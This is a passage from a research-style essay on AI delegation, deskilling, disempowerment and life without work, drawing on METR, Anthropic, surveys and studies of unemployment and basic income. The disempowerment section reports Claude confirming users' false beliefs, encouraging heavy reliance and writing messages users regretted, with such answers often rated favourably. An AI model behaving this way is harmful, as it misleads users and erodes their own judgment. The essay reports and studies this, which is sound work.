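Respondents to the same survey said that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate chart for a minor point. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the developers in 2025 had misjudged themselves, reported the smallest gains of any group.

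METR (2026) analysed records of how seven of its technical staff used the coding agent Claude Code in January, and estimated that it sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The author calls this a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower, because people pick tasks that suit the agent.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published by METR in November 2026, describes a newer experiment that avoids both self-reports and refusals. Researchers gave everyone eight working hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster, and randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a small pilot on one task, but it suggests that the incentive to delegate grew considerably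 between two generations of models. Because everyone had an AI, the experiment cannot show what people could still do without one.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues tested more directly whether people lose skills at work. They studied doctors at four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors then used it in some examinations but not in others.

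The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the introduction of AI caused the whole drop, doctors working without it would miss adenomas in about six more patients per hundred.

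The main objection is that nobody assigned patients at random. After the change, patients with a higher risk of adenomas may have been more likely to get an examination with AI, leaving lower-risk patients in the other group. This cannot explain the result by itself, because dividing the same kinds of patients differently between two groups would not lower the overall detection rate. The rate with AI was 25.3% (186 of 734), so the rate for all patients after the change was about 24%, still well below the earlier 28.4%.

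The adenoma detection rate could have fallen for other reasons. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after introducing AI, up from 795 in the three months before, and doctors with a heavier workload may search less carefully. The mix of patients may also have changed as the numbers grew. Either explanation would account for why doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had previously without it, although randomized trials have usually found that such systems raise detection.

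Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they built over thousands of examinations. If AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the marker and searched less actively, much as recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent less time on each application when their algorithm was better. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without the system, but the study did not follow the doctors long enough to find out. The study is weak evidence that AI has already made doctors worse, but it is a good reason to run a randomized trial in which some doctors regularly work without AI.

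### Who delegates and who collaborates

Anthropic's Economic Index covers a much wider group than METR's developers and the Polish doctors, who were specialists. It sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models into delegation, which it calls automation, and augmentation.

Delegation has not grown steadily. By September 2025, the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. But in January 2026, Anthropic found that augmentation had grown to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, its service for individual users. In augmentation, people learn something, revise work with Claude or ask for feedback. Automation still made up most of the traffic through Anthropic's programming interface, which firms use to build Claude into their own software.

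In June, Anthropic (2026) began publishing monthly figures that separate this business traffic from conversations in chat and in Cowork, its agent for office tasks. It also added a user survey. Women in the survey delegated less than men in similar occupations. Their automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower, and they spent more active time in chat.

The contrast between individuals and firms suggests that firms delegate more readily and that people do not always delegate as much as they can, though it partly reflects how the two use the service. For example, when a program uses Claude to sort an email, this looks like automation even if a person then answers the email. The shares also weight every conversation equally, however much work it involves and however important that work is. A request to translate a menu counts as much as a request to write a business plan, and an agent that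 works all night may do more than a hundred short chats.

According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, a working group at MIT reported in April 2026 on more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. Workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand, but the group found no consistent change in how much skill the work required. Workers in some jobs may still have lost skills, because supervising may take as much skill as operating but of a different kind, and the study looked at what jobs required, not at what workers could still do. EconoTimes also describes a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who worry that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions will pay less attention, and that long periods of automation will erode the skills they need to supervise.

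Companies still have good reason to keep people who can do the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The two models in the title had the highest scores of any available models on Epoch's capabilities index, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

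### A company that delegates heavily

Anthropic may be the closest example of a firm that has reorganised around AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Anthropic sells these agents and has an interest in presenting them as useful, but some of the findings are not especially flattering.

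Employees cannot read everything the agents produce. Reading it all would take even non-technical staff half the working week, so they build tools to monitor the agents instead. In the accounting firm, a partner can still review each client's books. At Anthropic's ratio of agents to people, she would have to rely on samples and on warnings from other software, and the calculation that assumes a check catches every failure would no longer apply.

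*The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) cites figures from the study showing that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires also fell, from 27% to 9%. A company that made this change while tripling its technical hiring would still take on as many juniors as before. But if many companies did so without hiring more technical staff, the profession would train far fewer beginners. Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more emphasis on judgment and autonomy and less on technical expertise.

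How much the company would lose by giving up its agents depends on how much they contribute. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates what this means for research, which also requires people to think, plan and discuss. If *C* is the amount of code, *O* the amount of other work and β the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding, a standard model gives their output as

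*Y* = *C*^β · *O*^(1−β)

Eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output if β is one half and the other work doesn't improve. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The figure could be closer to 2 if AI also writes longer code for the same purpose. Others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* similarly reports that developers with AI write much more code, but that the amount of new software they release rises less.

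METR has also assessed Anthropic from inside. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the result: Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively credits AI with some 80% of the acceleration. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the central estimate is right, Anthropic could not stop using its own agents without falling behind its rivals, even if its staff could still do the work by hand.

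### Layoffs, hiring and unemployment

If firms needed people much less, the change should eventually appear in the labour market. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), the bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers have recently laid off or discharged in an ordinary month. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend implied, though many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

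The reasons companies give for layoffs are weak evidence because nobody checks them and companies have reasons to misreport. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2022 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the firm more efficient. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI equipment, in which case AI caused the layoffs without doing the work of the people who left. Companies are just as likely to understate AI's role. A firm that fears bad publicity can blame the economy for jobs that AI has taken over, as in Drago and Laine's scenario, and many firms give no reason at all. Even an honest manager may not know how many people the firm would have kept without AI, because sales, interest rates and competitors' prices change at the same time.

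A count of layoffs also misses jobs that firms never fill. The accounting partners stopped hiring juniors but dismissed nobody, so they would add nothing to Goldman's total. This pattern seems to be common. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, in which people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies chose to buy Claude, so they may be further along than most in adopting AI, and the people interviewed may have been reluctant to discuss layoffs with a supplier.

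The national figures would fit such a pattern. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts US unemployment at 4.0% in November, which is low by historical standards, while hiring has stalled. The loss of 6,000 jobs is well within the survey's margin of error of more than 100,000. Low unemployment is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has already made a large part of the workforce unnecessary. But employers may also hire less because they expect weak sales or because fewer people are looking for work, so the stall in hiring does not show that AI has replaced newcomers.

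Unemployment is also an incomplete measure of bargaining power. An employee can ask for a raise more confidently if she could easily find another job, so she loses some bargaining power when other firms stop hiring, even if her own job is safe. Data on how often people resign and how much they gain by changing employers would show this loss earlier than the unemployment rate.

### Disempowerment in private conversations

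People may also give up influence over their own lives without any employer being involved. *Who's in Charge?* searches for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Its researchers, two of whom have affiliations outside Anthropic, call a person disempowered if her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Since a transcript seldom reveals somebody's true values, they mostly measured the potential for these three kinds of harm:

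- distortion of reality, as when Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is spying on her
- distortion of value judgments, as when a user relies on Claude to tell her whether she is a good person
- distortion of actions, as when a user has Claude write every message to her boyfriend and sends them unchanged

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The more capable Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. To test these ratings, the researchers compared some with human ratings, and over 95% were within one level of each other. This is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

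Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A rate this low is sensitive to rating errors. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the figure. But the researchers calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of this kind each day.

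Moderate or severe potential was much more common when people asked about their personal lives. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in less than 1% of those on software, which made up around 40% of all use. Studies of AI at work may therefore miss where people hand over the decisions that matter most to them.

Evidence of actual harm was rarer still. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have taken an action that conflicted with their values in 0.018%. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

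The researchers also looked for reliance. In some conversations, users consulted Claude on almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. It is unclear whether relying on Claude had driven other people away or whether these users turned to Claude because they had nobody else. To find out, the researchers would have had to follow the same people over time, but they saw only single conversations.

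None of this measures the loss of humanity's ability to steer its economy and governments. The researchers' definition excludes most deskilling. They do not consider someone who can no longer navigate by the stars disempowered if she has GPS, because she can still go where she wants. By that standard, the accounting firm's juniors would not be disempowered, though the firm would be vulnerable to its supplier's decisions.

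To study whether people object, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs up more often than average. They also became more common over the period, but this may only reflect who chose to leave a rating. For example, as models make fewer basic errors, fewer people might leave ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations would make up more of the sample.

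The ratings were different where users showed signs of harm. Users who had made a judgment or taken an action that conflicted with their values were less likely than average to approve, probably because many of them already regretted it. Those who had come to believe something false were more likely to approve, since they did not know it was false. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that people are well served. They can also affect later models, because AI companies use people's preferences in training. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not reduce the share of disempowering answers or increase it much.

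## What people say they want to hand over

When a user gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs up, the company learns that she liked it, but not whether she would rather have done the task herself. Several research teams have asked people directly which tasks they would give to a machine.

### Workers rating their own tasks

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about computer-based tasks from their own jobs. Workers rated how much they wanted an AI system to do each task for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), assuming it could do the task completely. They first had to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job if it were automated.

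The average rating was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. An average of 3 can hide strong disagreement. For example, half the bookkeepers in a survey may be eager to hand over bank reconciliations while the other half would hate to lose them.

When workers rated their willingness to delegate a task at 3 or more, they mostly wanted to free up time for more valuable work (69% of cases). Nearly half mentioned repetitive tasks or better quality, and about a quarter mentioned stress. People in arts, design and media were much less willing to delegate, and their average rating was above 3 for only 17% of their tasks. When workers described how they imagined using AI, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% doubted that AI was accurate or capable enough, about twice as many as feared losing their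 jobs. Better AI could remove the doubts about accuracy and capability, but it would make the fear of job loss worse.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how well existing systems could do each task. The experts' ratings correlated only weakly with the workers' wishes (a rank correlation of 0.17), so AI was not especially good at the tasks people most wanted to give up. For 47.5% of tasks, workers favoured more human involvement than the experts considered necessary. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a wish to stay in charge, but the survey asked how much collaboration each task would need, so some workers may have thought less of AI's abilities than the experts did. The experts' ratings are also out of date, because they date from when METR's time horizon was about an hour.

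### Everyday tasks a year later

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults who had used AI a similar question (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas such as travel, money and mental health. They again had to suppose that AI could do each task completely, but this time the question was "how much of the task would you want it to do?"

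People wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They were most willing to delegate communication, where 25% chose the entire task, and travel, where 21% did. They were least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32% chose none. For work tasks, the average answer was just below the middle of the scale. It was similar in Shao and colleagues' survey a year earlier, although AI had improved a great deal in between. The surveys' samples and questions differ too much for a close comparison, but there is no sign that people had become more willing to delegate their work.

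Trust in the AI predicted how much people wanted to delegate far better than concern about losing something fulfilling. After adjusting for other differences, Wheeler and colleagues found that each additional point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 0.47-point stronger wish to delegate. Each additional point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with a wish only 0.08 points weaker. At these rates, one more point of trust would outweigh a change from no worry to extreme worry. These are correlations, and people may report more trust because they like delegating. But if trust does drive the wish to delegate, more reliable AI could lead people to give up tasks they now want to keep.

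In their own words, many respondents described an AI that does most of the work but leaves the final decision to them. One wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and consider it a central finding. However, only 9% of the answers explicitly asked for a right to review, approve or overrule, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Others may have taken that right for granted, but their answers don't show whether they did.

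### Whether AI users feel more in control

Beacock and colleagues studied how AI affects people's sense of agency, which they define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. Between April and July 2025, 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore recorded video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. The study did not measure agency on a scale, so the researchers can describe how it changed but not by how much.

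Participants most commonly said that AI had made them more capable. A parent in Singapore used a chatbot to learn about autism services for their son, and could then judge whether the specialists knew their subject. "I no longer feel that I'm out of control," the parent said. But participants generally did not feel more able to influence the government, the labour market or AI itself. An actor in Berlin said "I can't stop it" about AI's effects on society.

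People with unstable lives tended to report the largest gains. One woman who had lost a parent and grown apart from her friends called her chatbot a "big sister" and said it had transformed her life. *Who's in Charge?* likewise found that many people who relied heavily on Claude had lost other sources of support. A person can therefore feel much more in control while becoming more dependent on the AI that makes them feel that way.

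These users felt more in control of their own affairs, but this may not apply to people who delegate whole tasks to agents, since participants mainly used ordinary chatbots. The study also would not have included anyone who had stopped using AI because it made them feel helpless.

### Whether people want to work at all

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) cites a US poll in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Ramamurti, who published the poll in December 2025, concludes in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that most Americans want what a paid job gives them even if they are not required to have one. Merit America (2025), a nonprofit that trains workers, similarly reports that more than three quarters of low-wage American workers would still seek meaningful work if a guaranteed income let them live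 comfortably.

People sound less attached to work when the question is about their present job. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, and asked those with jobs how much guaranteed income, as a percentage of their salary, they would need to quit. Most said they would quit for their full salary. The median answer was 70% among those who worked mainly for the pay and 80% among those who mainly valued the work itself. But a fifth of all workers said they would keep their jobs even if offered 120%, the highest amount in the survey.

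These findings are compatible, because someone can believe that people need jobs and still want to leave their own. In Jacobs's survey, people's plans for what to do next depended on why they worked. Of those who worked mainly for pay, 79% would turn to leisure or travel. Of those who mainly valued status, 55% would look for another job, start a business or do other formal work.

Jacobs finds that only 26% of workers are motivated mainly by pay and benefits, but this figure depends on how workers with tied motives are classified. About 2,000 of the 6,224 classified workers rated two or three motives equally highly. Jacobs assigned each of them to whichever of those motives workers overall least often rated so highly, which favoured motives other than pay. If Jacobs had counted all of them as working mainly for pay, the share could have been as high as 58%.

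Nearly 1,000 voters gave their own suggestions for what could replace today's jobs in Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), an April survey of 2,702 registered voters. Many proposed caring for others or learning a skilled trade, and some questioned whether people should still have to earn their income.

### Wary of AI but using it

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) polled 2,140 American adults in late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under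 human control. In a poll of lower-wage workers covered by Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026), 70% said they would stop the development of AI that could eliminate many jobs.

Many people use AI despite such doubts. According to Jacobs, two thirds of British adults say they have used a chatbot, but only 14% of Britons expect AI's economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens. This suggests that at least about half of British adults have used a chatbot without expecting ordinary people to benefit.

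People can worry about AI and still use it without being inconsistent. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could ask a chatbot for recipes every evening without making those trucks arrive any sooner. Other people do contribute to what worries them, as when an accountant who fears for her profession lets an AI agent do her bookkeeping.

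One possible explanation is that people delegate dull tasks and keep the rest, so their own use doesn't resemble what they fear. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate tasks from their jobs on five questions about how pointless each one felt. They also asked how much workers wanted AI to do each task, in almost the same words as Shao and colleagues. When a task scored one standard deviation higher on pointlessness, the wish to hand it over was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale. The same people gave both ratings, so general dissatisfaction with a job could explain part of the link. But Shao and colleagues also found that workers were less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed.

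AI may also take over tasks that people enjoy. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, used patents to identify the tasks AI is most likely to affect. Workers associated these tasks more strongly with happiness and with freedom in how they work than they did tasks AI is less likely to affect. The evidence is limited because Ranjit and colleagues used a language model to extend the workers' ratings from 171 tasks to more than 10,000. A similar result for creativity disappeared when they used only the workers' own ratings.

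Dull tasks can also be worth keeping, as bookkeeping was for the accounting firm's juniors, who learned their trade from it.

People may also gain from their own use of AI while losing from everyone else's. Suppose an agent is worth $50 a month to an accountant, but its spread through the profession lowers her pay by $80 a month. If she alone gives it up, she loses the $50 and still bears almost all of the $80 loss. So she keeps using it, though she would be better off if nobody did. The competing firms in the layoff trap have the same problem.

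Jacobs's survey provides some support for this explanation, since American and British workers considered AI worse for society than for themselves. Beacock and colleagues' participants also felt that AI helped them personally but worried about its wider effects. But Danish and Indian workers in Jacobs's survey considered AI worse for themselves than for society. The American and British answers may also reflect a more general habit, because people in many surveys judge their own circumstances more favourably than their country's. A better test would be to ask regular users whether they would support a limit that also applied to them. If this explanation is right, many should say yes.

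Finally, employers may decide what to hand over, whatever their workers want. Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey, and 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers had relatively little wish to automate. The number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between tasks workers wanted to give up and tasks they wanted to keep. This suggests that founders pay little attention to workers' wishes, though it does not show that employers bought the products.

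Pressure from employers cannot explain why people use AI in their own time, however. Wheeler and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 70% of ChatGPT conversations had nothing to do with work. Employers also didn't compel the developers who refused to work without AI in METR's trial. Such pressure probably explains part of the gap at work, and dullness helps explain which tasks people delegate. But if someone freely uses AI for tasks she enjoys and still wants it to spread more slowly, her position makes more sense if she benefits from using AI herself but is worse off when other people use it.

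### Why wishes may not predict choices

Respondents to Wheeler and colleagues' survey typically said they would pay $5 a month or less for an AI service that handled a single everyday task, and nearly a third of answers were zero. The technical workers in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. The groups and products differ, but nobody in either survey had to pay, so neither figure is a reliable guide to what people would spend.

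The questions about tasks also leave out competition, which can push an accounting partner to replace juniors she would rather keep. The juniors may want to keep the work too, but she can replace them without asking. To predict what a firm will do, researchers would need to know what its owners would choose at particular prices and what they expect competitors to do.

In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of that task. Trying it may have made them more willing, or they may have tried it because they were already willing. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving a randomly chosen group access to an agent and asking everyone the same questions before and after.

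Fear of losing a job may also lower the income people would accept to quit. In Jacobs's survey, 37% of workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years. Workers who considered this more likely would quit for a smaller guaranteed income. Each standard deviation of perceived threat was associated with a drop of two to four percentage points of salary. Jacobs cautions that pessimistic people may both expect to lose their jobs and ask for less. But if the fear itself lowers the income people ask for, more of them may say they are willing to give up work as AI spreads, even if they value their work as much as before.

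## People who already live without having to work

Jacobs's respondents had to imagine giving up their jobs, but other people already live without one, or could. Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind review research on how these people fare. Their review covers the unemployed, lottery winners, retirees, people who live on a partner's income, and citizens of Gulf states, many of whom have held undemanding government jobs. Keynes feared that ordinary people would handle leisure as badly as the idle rich of his day. The evidence is mixed, with retirees mostly doing well and the unemployed mostly doing badly.

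### Losing a job

Unemployed people are less healthy and less satisfied than people with jobs, but bad health can also cause people to lose their jobs. Researchers address this problem by studying plants that close and dismiss everyone, including the healthy. Chan and colleagues cite a Danish study by Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen, who found that losing a job this way raised the risk of death by 79% in the first year. Twenty years later, the risk was still 11% higher. Few people of working age die in any one year, so the number of additional deaths is small. If three workers in a thousand would normally have died, a 79% increase means two or three more deaths.

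Denmark has a strong welfare system, so poverty is unlikely to explain all of this harm, but money does matter. Carlos Riumallo-Herl and colleagues found that plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have better benefits. Savings protected the Americans, while wealth made no difference in Europe. The two continents' different attitudes to work could explain part of this gap, but within the United States, too, unemployment raises suicide rates less in states with more generous benefits.

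How unhappy the unemployed seem also depends on what researchers ask them. Andreas Knabe and colleagues found that unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but were in about the same mood over an average day. They had more time for leisure, which most people enjoy more than working. A survey of daily moods could therefore show that a jobless population was quite content even if most people in it thought their lives were going badly.

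### Free time in Marienthal

*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel (first published in 1933), describes an Austrian village that had grown up around a textile factory. The factory shut down in 1929 and 1930. When the researchers arrived in the winter of 1931, nobody had work in 367 of the village's 478 households. They collected household budgets, library records and diaries of how people spent the day, and measured villagers' walking speed from behind a window.

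*Marienthal*, a 1933 study of an Austrian village whose factory had closed, calls the unemployed men's free time "a tragic gift". Men stood about in the street for hours and could hardly say afterwards what they had done. One man described the hour from ten to eleven as "In the meantime midday comes around" and had nothing to report for the next hour. Of a hundred men, 88 wore no watch. Library loans fell by 49% in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. The women were busy all day because they still had households to run, so the book calls them unpaid rather than unemployed. Many of them still wanted to return to the factory, and not only for the wages, even though working there had meant doing housework late at night.

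The village also grew politically quieter. The Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members between 1927 and 1931, and its main newspaper lost 60% of its subscribers, although both charged the unemployed very little. Fist fights after party meetings, once fairly common, stopped. But villagers reported each other more often for working while drawing relief. The authorities received nine such reports in 1928–29 and 28 in 1930–31, 21 of which were unfounded.

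This is some evidence that people who are no longer needed may stop objecting. After the villagers lost their bargaining power at work, they did less to defend themselves through politics. But unemployment evidently does not always make people passive. Jahoda and colleagues point out that political conflict in Germany grew fiercer during the same depression.

The effects of idleness are also hard to separate from those of poverty. Incomes had fallen to about a quarter of normal wages, and morale was lower in families with less money. Families the researchers classed as "unbroken" had 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, the resigned had 30, those in despair 25 and the apathetic 19. The relief rules also enforced some of the idleness, because anyone who did paid work of any kind could lose his relief. One man lost his for earning a little money with a mouth organ. People with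 a comfortable income and permission to take odd jobs might have used the time better. Even in Marienthal, the theatre club recovered from the first shock and put on ten productions in 1930, up from four the year before.

### Paid work compared with the same money

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated work from income by giving some Rohingya refugees from Myanmar a job and others the same money without one. The refugees live in camps in Bangladesh, where they cannot legally take formal jobs, and only 11% of the participants had worked in the previous month. Participants spent about eight hours a day on leisure, including napping and sitting idle.

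The researchers randomly divided 745 adults into three groups. The first group got a job walking around their part of the camp four times a day and counting what their neighbours were doing. The job took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, for two months. The second group received the same money just for answering a weekly survey, and the third answered the survey for only a small fee.

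Compared with the third group, the job raised people's scores by 0.21 units on an index that combines standardised measures such as depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth. Cash alone raised them by 0.06, which could be due to chance. At the end, about two thirds of the workers agreed to work another week for no pay. Roughly three quarters of those would do so even if it meant giving up about $2.50 they could have earned from an easier activity. A typical participant had about that much in savings.

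The job took seven and a half hours a week, half of Keynes's fifteen-hour week, so people may need far less than a full-time job to get some of the benefits of work. The work also doesn't seem to need to be economically necessary, since the researchers created this job for the experiment. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that social contact or serving the community explained the gain.

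However, feeling valuable may partly depend on having something that others lack. Few people in the camp had work, and a job might have raised a worker's standing less if everyone had one. The refugees had also survived mass violence, and 78% of them screened positive for depression at the start. The researchers warn against extending the result to other settings. In a 2021 version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues reported that the benefits went mainly to men, which fits a broader pattern of unemployment hurting men more than women.

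*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates a later programme in Marienthal itself, which ran from 2020 to 2024 and guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Participation was voluntary, but nobody who was offered a job after the initial training turned it down. The researchers randomly chose which of the first 62 participants would start four months before the rest. After a few months of work, the early starters reported more structure in their day, more social contact, a stronger sense of shared purpose and more recognition than those still waiting. Their incomes had also risen, so unlike the refugee experiment, this one does not separate the effects of work from those of money. Those still waiting seemed to feel better than similar people in other towns, so the prospect of a job may provide some of the benefits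 that people attribute to having one.

### Lottery wins and monthly payments

Most people who win a lottery keep working. Chan and colleagues report that 85% to 89% did so in several American and Swedish studies. *Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) found that fewer than 12% of Swedish winners quit, 16% cut their hours, about 24% took a period of unpaid full-time leave, and 62% did none of these. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) used the random allocation of prizes among Swedish players to estimate that winners' lifetime earnings fall by about 11 cents for every extra dollar they win.

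These findings are relevant to Becker and Rayo's explanation of Keynes's mistake. Lottery winners, like the heirs Keynes knew, get richer without a rise in their hourly pay, and they work only a little less.

This is weaker evidence of a love of work than it may appear, because many winners still need their wages. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in 2026 dollars, or about $13,000 a year if spread over thirty years. In one American study the average prize was $7.2 million, but only $5.2 million among those who kept working. If 15% stopped working, their average prize must have been about $18.5 million, though a few very large prizes could account for much of the difference. But $5.2 million is plenty to live on, so at least some winners must have kept their jobs for reasons other than money.

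Regular payments have a similar effect. In a trial run by OpenResearch, a nonprofit research group, and its partners, 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years, which raised their household income by about 40%. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the larger payments reduced labour market participation by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. For each dollar received, recipients' income from other sources fell by about 16 cents and their households' by about 29 cents, since partners also worked less. Recipients spent the freed time mainly on leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement.

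A smaller German trial paid 107 single people €1,200 a month for three years. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether recipients had a job, and its results rule out a change of more than five percentage points in the share employed. Recipients reported working about 1.3 hours less a week than the control group, and about 3% more of them enrolled in training or education.

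Neither trial shows what people would do if they never had to work again. The payments ended after three years, and anyone who quit would then have had to find another job. The American payments were also too small to support most households by themselves. The trials do show that a modest, temporary income does not lead many people to stop working.

The American recipients were happier than the control group only in the first year, but Swedish lottery winners seem to have benefited for longer. econlife (2023) describes research on 3,362 winners that found no decline in their wellbeing 5 to 22 years after they won, and Quartz reports that they were still more satisfied years later. One possible reason is that the Swedes had more security. They invested much of their money and spent it slowly, whereas the Americans spent nearly all of theirs each month and knew when the payments would stop.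 If so, how long people can count on an income may matter as much to them as its size.

### Retirement

More than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives, according to Chan and colleagues. Mo Wang followed people as they retired and found that about 70% felt much the same throughout. Another 25% became less happy at first and then recovered, and about 5% steadily became happier, often after leaving a job that had made them miserable. No group became permanently less happy, but the data included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, so the study may have missed some who coped worst.

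Retirement seems to weaken people's minds. Comparing retirees with workers would exaggerate the effect, because people whose memory is failing have a reason to retire. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis therefore used differences between countries' pension rules, which lead people to retire at different ages regardless of how good their memory is. They found that early retirement caused a significant drop in cognitive ability. Countries differ in other ways too, but later studies within the United States and Britain also found a decline.

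This deskilling is more general than an accountant's loss of bookkeeping skills. It could matter a lot in a society that expected its citizens to understand and correct the machines that supported them. Those citizens might never have worked, so it is hard to predict what would happen to them from studies of people who stop working at 60.

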